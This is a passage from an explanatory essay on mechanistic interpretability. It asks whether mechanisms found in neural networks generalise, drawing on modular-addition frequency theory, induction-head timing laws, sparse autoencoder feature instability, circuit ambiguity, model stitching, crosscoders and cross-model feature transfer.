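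This account applies more widely partly because it leaves out how the network combines its two inputs. It therefore cannot predict that a Pizza network will score 3 + 3 higher than 2 + 4, the evidence that distinguished Pizza from Clock.

It does predict how the number of frequencies should grow with the modulus. If a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that:

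m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here n is the modulus. Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance (ρ = 0.9) of a 10% margin (δ = 0.1) when the modulus is 113, and eight are enough when it is 1,130. Earlier theory, for simpler networks, predicted that they would learn every available frequency, which means 56 for a modulus of 113 and 565 for 1,130. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks over a wide range of moduli, and the counts closely followed logarithmic curves.

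That is a new prediction, and it could easily have failed. But they fitted the curves to the counts, so they tested the logarithmic shape more than the exact numbers. The inequality shows only that a few frequencies are enough, not that a trained network will learn only a few. One-layer networks without attention learn all the frequencies if they receive the numbers directly instead of through a learned set of coordinates. McCracken and colleagues found that adding such coordinates, or another layer, sharply reduces the number of frequencies learned, and they say they don't know why.

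The researchers first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus has factors. But networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that did not, so the researchers turned to the approximate version. This version also explains networks that add modulo a prime, but it is harder to refute. They conjecture that the account extends to all groups, but they have not tested the many groups that lie between modular addition and shuffles.

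Some evidence also comes from another architecture. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also rely on a few frequencies when they learn modular addition.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Nobody has a formula for a language model's scores that compares with the one for modular addition. Some researchers have instead tried to predict when induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, derived an equation from 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained 29 of these themselves and took the other six from the Pythia family. The number of tokens N that a model reads before its induction heads begin to form is:

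N ≈ 574,000 × B<sup>0.63</sup> × C<sup>0.38</sup>

B is the number of passages the model processes before each weight update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the equation gives about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. Model size made no detectable difference.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this was for the same 35 models that Aoyama and colleagues had used to fit the equation. Some of the agreement also comes from the conversion to tokens. They had fitted the equation to numbers of updates, and converting these to tokens multiplies both the predicted and observed numbers by the same factor, B × C.

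They also tested the equation on models left out of the fit. They fitted it to 28 models, predicted the other seven, and repeated this until they had predicted every model once. On their main measure, the equation accounted for 77% to 93% of the variance in the number of updates. This is good evidence that the equation carries over to similar models. But 29 of the 35 models had the same learning rate and were trained mostly on text from the same web collection, so the fit usually included models very similar to those being predicted. Fitting the equation without any Pythia models and then predicting all six would be closer to what physiologists did when they moved to a new species.

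The equation may not hold for other kinds of data. It predicts that doubling the length of the passages makes induction heads form after 35% fewer updates, but 30% more tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that induction heads form more slowly with longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar result from an artificial recall task. They suggest that a longer passage makes the right earlier token harder to find, but in ordinary text also contains more repetition to learn from.

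To predict how strong induction heads become, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text. They varied how often a token repeated an earlier one, and how often the next token also matched the one that had followed it earlier. If 10% of tokens are repeats, their second equation predicts heads of half the maximum strength when the next token matches 37% of the time. If 90% are repeats, a 16% match rate is enough. They reported the equation's accuracy on the same 60 models they fitted it to, so it has not passed a test on new networks. On their main measure, no induction heads formed in models trained on text where each token was chosen independently of the one before, however often tokens repeated.

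### Scaling laws and mechanisms

The most successful predictions about new language models come from scaling laws, which do not describe mechanisms. They relate a model's average error in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the error falls by about 16% when the number of parameters grows tenfold, if nothing else limits the model. In 2023 OpenAI reported a test on a network that was not used in the fit. It said it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

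But a scaling law would stay the same if networks reached that error in entirely different ways. Like the limit on a cell's ATP, it describes many cases without explaining them. Nanda and colleagues similarly point out that the smooth fall in average error as models grow does not explain why some abilities appear abruptly.

The equation for the timing of induction heads concerns a mechanism, but it has no term for the previous-token head or anything else inside the network, and Aoyama and colleagues estimated it with the same statistical method Kaplan used. Gautam Reddy's 2023 model of an induction head is closer to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, because its three parameters directly set how the head divides its attention. Reddy developed it for an artificial classification task. A much harder test would be to fit it to heads in one language model and then predict their effect on new text.

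### Can large models have an exact theory?

The hopeful view is that exact theories will start with small networks and extend to larger ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies in trained networks emerge from random starting weights. It compares the process to a lottery, in which some frequencies start with an advantage by chance and win. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that researchers might one day predict a network's features from its starting weights. A theory that could do this for a new seed would predict what now varies most unpredictably between networks. Aoyama and colleagues expect that their timing result may hold for models larger than those they studied.

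Others can reasonably reply that even modular addition is a difficult case, because networks add in several ways and small changes in design switch them from one to another. Zhong and colleagues therefore think researchers should map which algorithms appear under which conditions, instead of looking for a single solution. Modular addition also has a known mathematical structure that suggested what to look for, and nobody knows of a comparable structure for most of what a language model does. Chughtai and colleagues accept that if mechanisms do not carry over from small networks, researchers should concentrate on automated tools for analysing each large model directly.

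A theory can be exact even when the parts it describes vary. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations did not need to track each randomly opening channel, because the channels were of a few types and acted independently. A language model has far fewer attention heads than a neuron has channels, the heads have many different functions, and those in later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Averages over many heads may therefore follow simple laws, while the circuit for a particular task still has to be worked out in each model.

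## Can experiments link mechanisms found in different networks?

Biochemists could mix bacterial transfer RNA with rabbit ribosomes because they knew what a transfer RNA was and could purify it. An interpretability researcher can copy activations from one network to another in seconds, but first has to decide which activations form a component and where that component belongs in the second network. Individual neurons rarely match between networks trained from different random seeds, so many researchers work with features instead.

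### Splitting activations into features

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a list of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up one fixed direction d for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength:

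ĥ = b + z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>F</sub>d<sub>F</sub>

Here b is a constant, and the directions make up the autoencoder's dictionary. Training brings the rebuilt ĥ close to h while keeping most strengths at zero. A TopK autoencoder, for example, might keep the 64 largest of 16,384 strengths and set the rest to zero. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and label it, for example, as "percent signs".

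This procedure doesn't guarantee that two autoencoders will find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched the 32,768 features of one autoencoder one-to-one with those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible on average. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a larger dictionary, 30% were. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

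The language model was the same throughout, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Many of the unmatched features had clear labels, but a clear label is weak evidence that a network uses a feature. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also yield features with plausible labels.

Others have replied that researchers can reduce the instability. In *Position*, which urges researchers to make consistency a priority, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on a different layer of the same Pythia model. Their matched pairs had an average similarity of about 0.80. They picked the training settings that gave the best agreement across three runs, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one. An average is also more lenient than a count, since it would still be 0.63 if 42% of pairs had a similarity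 of 0.95 and the others 0.4. Common features matched much better than rare ones, with an average of 0.96 for the 33 most frequent and 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace of the activations each time. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders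 from those that reappeared most often. These were more stable than the originals and reconstructed the activations about as well.

Researchers can't recognise a stable dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens with one designed for 500 million. Only 2% of features strictly matched the largest run's at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. Very small dictionaries are more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match rate across five seeds for a dictionary of 15 features, but 15 features describe a network much more coarsely than 32,768 do.

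### One task, eighty-five circuits

Researchers can also disagree about how the parts fit together. Take the function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The methods always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ. To find out which method a network uses, researchers replace some of its activations. Suppose they suspect that certain neurons compute "a or b". They run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, record those neurons' activations, and paste them in while the network runs on 0 and 0. If the network uses the first method, it now has "a or b" = 1 and "a and b" = 0, so its output should change from 0 to 1.

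Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers on their own, and on average 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each as logic gates. They also ran replacement tests for two candidate algorithms, and 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' steps to neurons passed perfectly. These included assignments for both algorithms, so a perfect score did not show which one the network used.

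A task with four possible inputs gives few chances to tell algorithms apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, though only up to about four gates. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

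Méloux and colleagues note that any of these explanations may be adequate for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Someone who wants to know how it works could set stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the neurons left out of the circuit. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough.

This ambiguity can mislead researchers when they compare networks. They might find one circuit in network A and another in network B, and report a difference even though each network contains both circuits. Or they might search through the thousands of circuits in each network until they find a pair that matches.

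### Stitching networks together

In model stitching, the early layers of one network process a text, a fitted map translates the resulting activations, and the later layers of another network produce the output. If a simple map is enough, the two networks probably arrange information in similar ways.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined small and large models from the same family with affine maps, which multiply one model's activations by a matrix and add a constant vector. They fitted the maps to reproduce the other model's activations rather than to improve its predictions. The table gives the average error in predicting the next token.

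| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 medium could complete a computation begun in GPT-2 small about as well as GPT-2 small could. The Gemma result was worse. Error rose from 2.52 to 3.28, which means that the stitched model typically gave the right token less than half the probability that the small model gave it. These were fairly easy cases, since the two models in each pair came from the same family and were trained on the same data.

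The maps are still useful. Chen and colleagues used one to transfer an autoencoder from the smaller Pythia model to the larger. The transferred autoencoder performed poorly at first, but with further training it performed well, using 30–50% less compute than training from scratch.

### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can train one dictionary on both models at once, so they don't have to match two separate ones. In this shared dictionary, called a crosscoder, each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in one model shrinks to almost zero length, the feature seems to belong only to the other model.

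In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues used this method to compare the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version its developers fine-tuned for conversation. They found that the usual penalty for active features can shrink a feature's direction in one model to zero even when that model has the feature, so the crosscoder shows a difference between the models that isn't there. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features greatly reduced the problem.

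### Moving a feature from A to B

A part exchange between networks tests more than whether their features look alike, because the transferred feature has to do something in its new network. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved a feature from Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained only on text, into Qwen3-VL 2B, which also accepts pictures:

1. For each word, they found the direction in each model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Subtracting Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant" gave the feature to be moved.
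2. They fitted a map from Llama's directions to Qwen's using 1,446 other words.
3. They applied the map to the elephant-minus-dog direction and added the result to Qwen's activations while it processed a photograph of a dog.
4. They asked Qwen what was in the picture. Its answer changed from "dog" to "elephant".

The map was a rotation, the kind McCann had used to transfer features between separately trained transformers. Qwen's training data also included text about elephants, so the two models' training overlapped. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used 19 image classifiers trained without any text. They fitted rotations on nearly 600 class names, excluding close relatives of the 120 other classes they used for testing. A direction from a language model raised the intended object's score above those of almost all other objects. However, people had chosen the classifiers' categories and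 labelled the pictures, so human concepts had shaped both kinds of model.

Between language models, the rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. Both directions in that comparison came from another model, so it doesn't show how much of the effect survives transfer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared transferred directions with the target model's own. If a model's own direction for positive sentiment raises the log-odds of positive words by 2.0 and a transferred one raises them by 1.2, the transferred direction keeps 60% of the effect. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment among three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using linear maps fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. To make the comparison fair, they set the steering strength for each direction so that it changed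 the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

The transferred directions kept between 44% and 93% of the steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes, which read whether a concept is present without changing anything. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance and did better than steering in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models may be more alike in how they represent a concept than in how they act on it, but nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set beforehand. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral texts, which may account for part of the loss. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with transferred directions mostly working about as well as the originals when the models' output vocabularies had a similar geometry.

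### How a map can create the match

The weak point of these experiments is the map, which may be flexible enough to match unrelated things. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each position, but Murphy and Brostow used only 1,446 words to fit their map to Qwen. An unrestricted linear map could therefore send each word to any target, such as "river" to Qwen's direction for "lamp", and still fit perfectly. A rotation has much less freedom because it keeps the angles between directions within the part of the space it carries over. If "dog" and "wolf" are close together in Llama, a rotation has to keep them close together in Qwen.

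A map can also do part of the task itself if researchers train it to make the second network succeed. In 2025 Damian Smith, Harvey Mannering and Antonia Marcu showed that networks trained on entirely different tasks, and even clusters of random noise, can be stitched successfully into image classifiers. The later layers needed only inputs they could sort into the right classes, and the map learned to produce them.

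Researchers can test the map on held-out words or tasks to see whether it has captured anything beyond the examples used to fit it. They can also refit it on shuffled pairs, as Murphy and Brostow did, to measure how much of the match any pairing would produce. A third control is to repeat the experiment with an untrained network in place of A. If its features steer B just as well, A's training contributed nothing to the result.

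The simplest control is to push B in a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards the concept "unknown" and looked at questions that a model had answered wrongly but could answer correctly on another try. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while a random push with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The corrections are therefore not evidence that the direction helped a model retrieve facts. Steering did produce admissions of ignorance much more often than a random push did.

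### Do interventions work on new data?

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026), a paper on causal inference in interpretability, argues that findings often fail to generalise because the evidence supports only a narrower claim than the one made. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the layer contains information about refusal. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the same change would work against a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards.

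The evidence on new data is mixed. Joshi and colleagues cite Daniel Tan and colleagues, who found in 2024 that how well a steering direction works varies greatly between inputs. Many directions still worked when the prompts changed, but some failed after reasonable changes of wording. Chen and colleagues also got mixed results when they transferred directions for the language of a reply from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, so an average result would have described few of the languages.

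Circuits have the same problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how researchers can find a substantially different circuit when they replace the examples used in the search with equivalent ones or paraphrase the prompts. Researchers therefore need to vary the prompts within one network before they compare two, or they could mistake the effect of different wording for a difference between the networks.

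### Five principles

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for turning local findings into cumulative knowledge, drawn largely from the history of neuroscience:

1. Treat the choice of part, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a network contains from the information it uses.
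3. Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models, and then reconsider the choice of part.

Before any of these, researchers should ask how much a result depends on how they measured it. In a zebra finch experiment cited in support of the third principle, suddenly silencing one brain region immediately stopped a finch from singing properly, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Similarly, when researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components partly compensate for the loss.

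The elephant experiment satisfies the second principle, since the added direction changed Qwen's answer. It does less well on the fourth, because it doesn't trace the steps by which Qwen gets from that direction to the word "elephant". Llama and Qwen could share the direction but process it differently.

The fifth principle is the most relevant to generality, and Hu and colleagues illustrate it with the unstable autoencoder features. If individual features change from seed to seed but the region they cover stays the same, it may be better to compare regions. But the principles don't specify how similar two regions must be to count as the same, and nobody has yet shown that findings accumulate faster when researchers follow these principles.

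### Full access without standard parts

Interpretability researchers have better access to their subject than any biologist had. They can record every activation in an open model, set one activation to an exact value, and rerun the same input with nothing else changed. Repetition is also easy, at least for small models and autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues could train 96 copies of their instrument, but a biology laboratory that doubts a stain can't easily make 96 versions of it.

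Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what to record. Rival biochemists could all weigh out citrate, but two interpretability teams may each find a feature they label "percent signs" and still need a similarity threshold to decide whether it is the same feature.

Interpretability researchers have no standard preparation either. GPT-2 and the Pythia models come close because many teams use them, but the teams choose different layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of training data. Paulo and Belrose's 42%, Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% and Song and colleagues' 0.80 all describe how well features agree across seeds, but they come from different layers and use different measures, so nobody can tell from these figures alone which method is the most stable. Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely and to test new methods on shared benchmarks, including artificial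 data whose true features are known.
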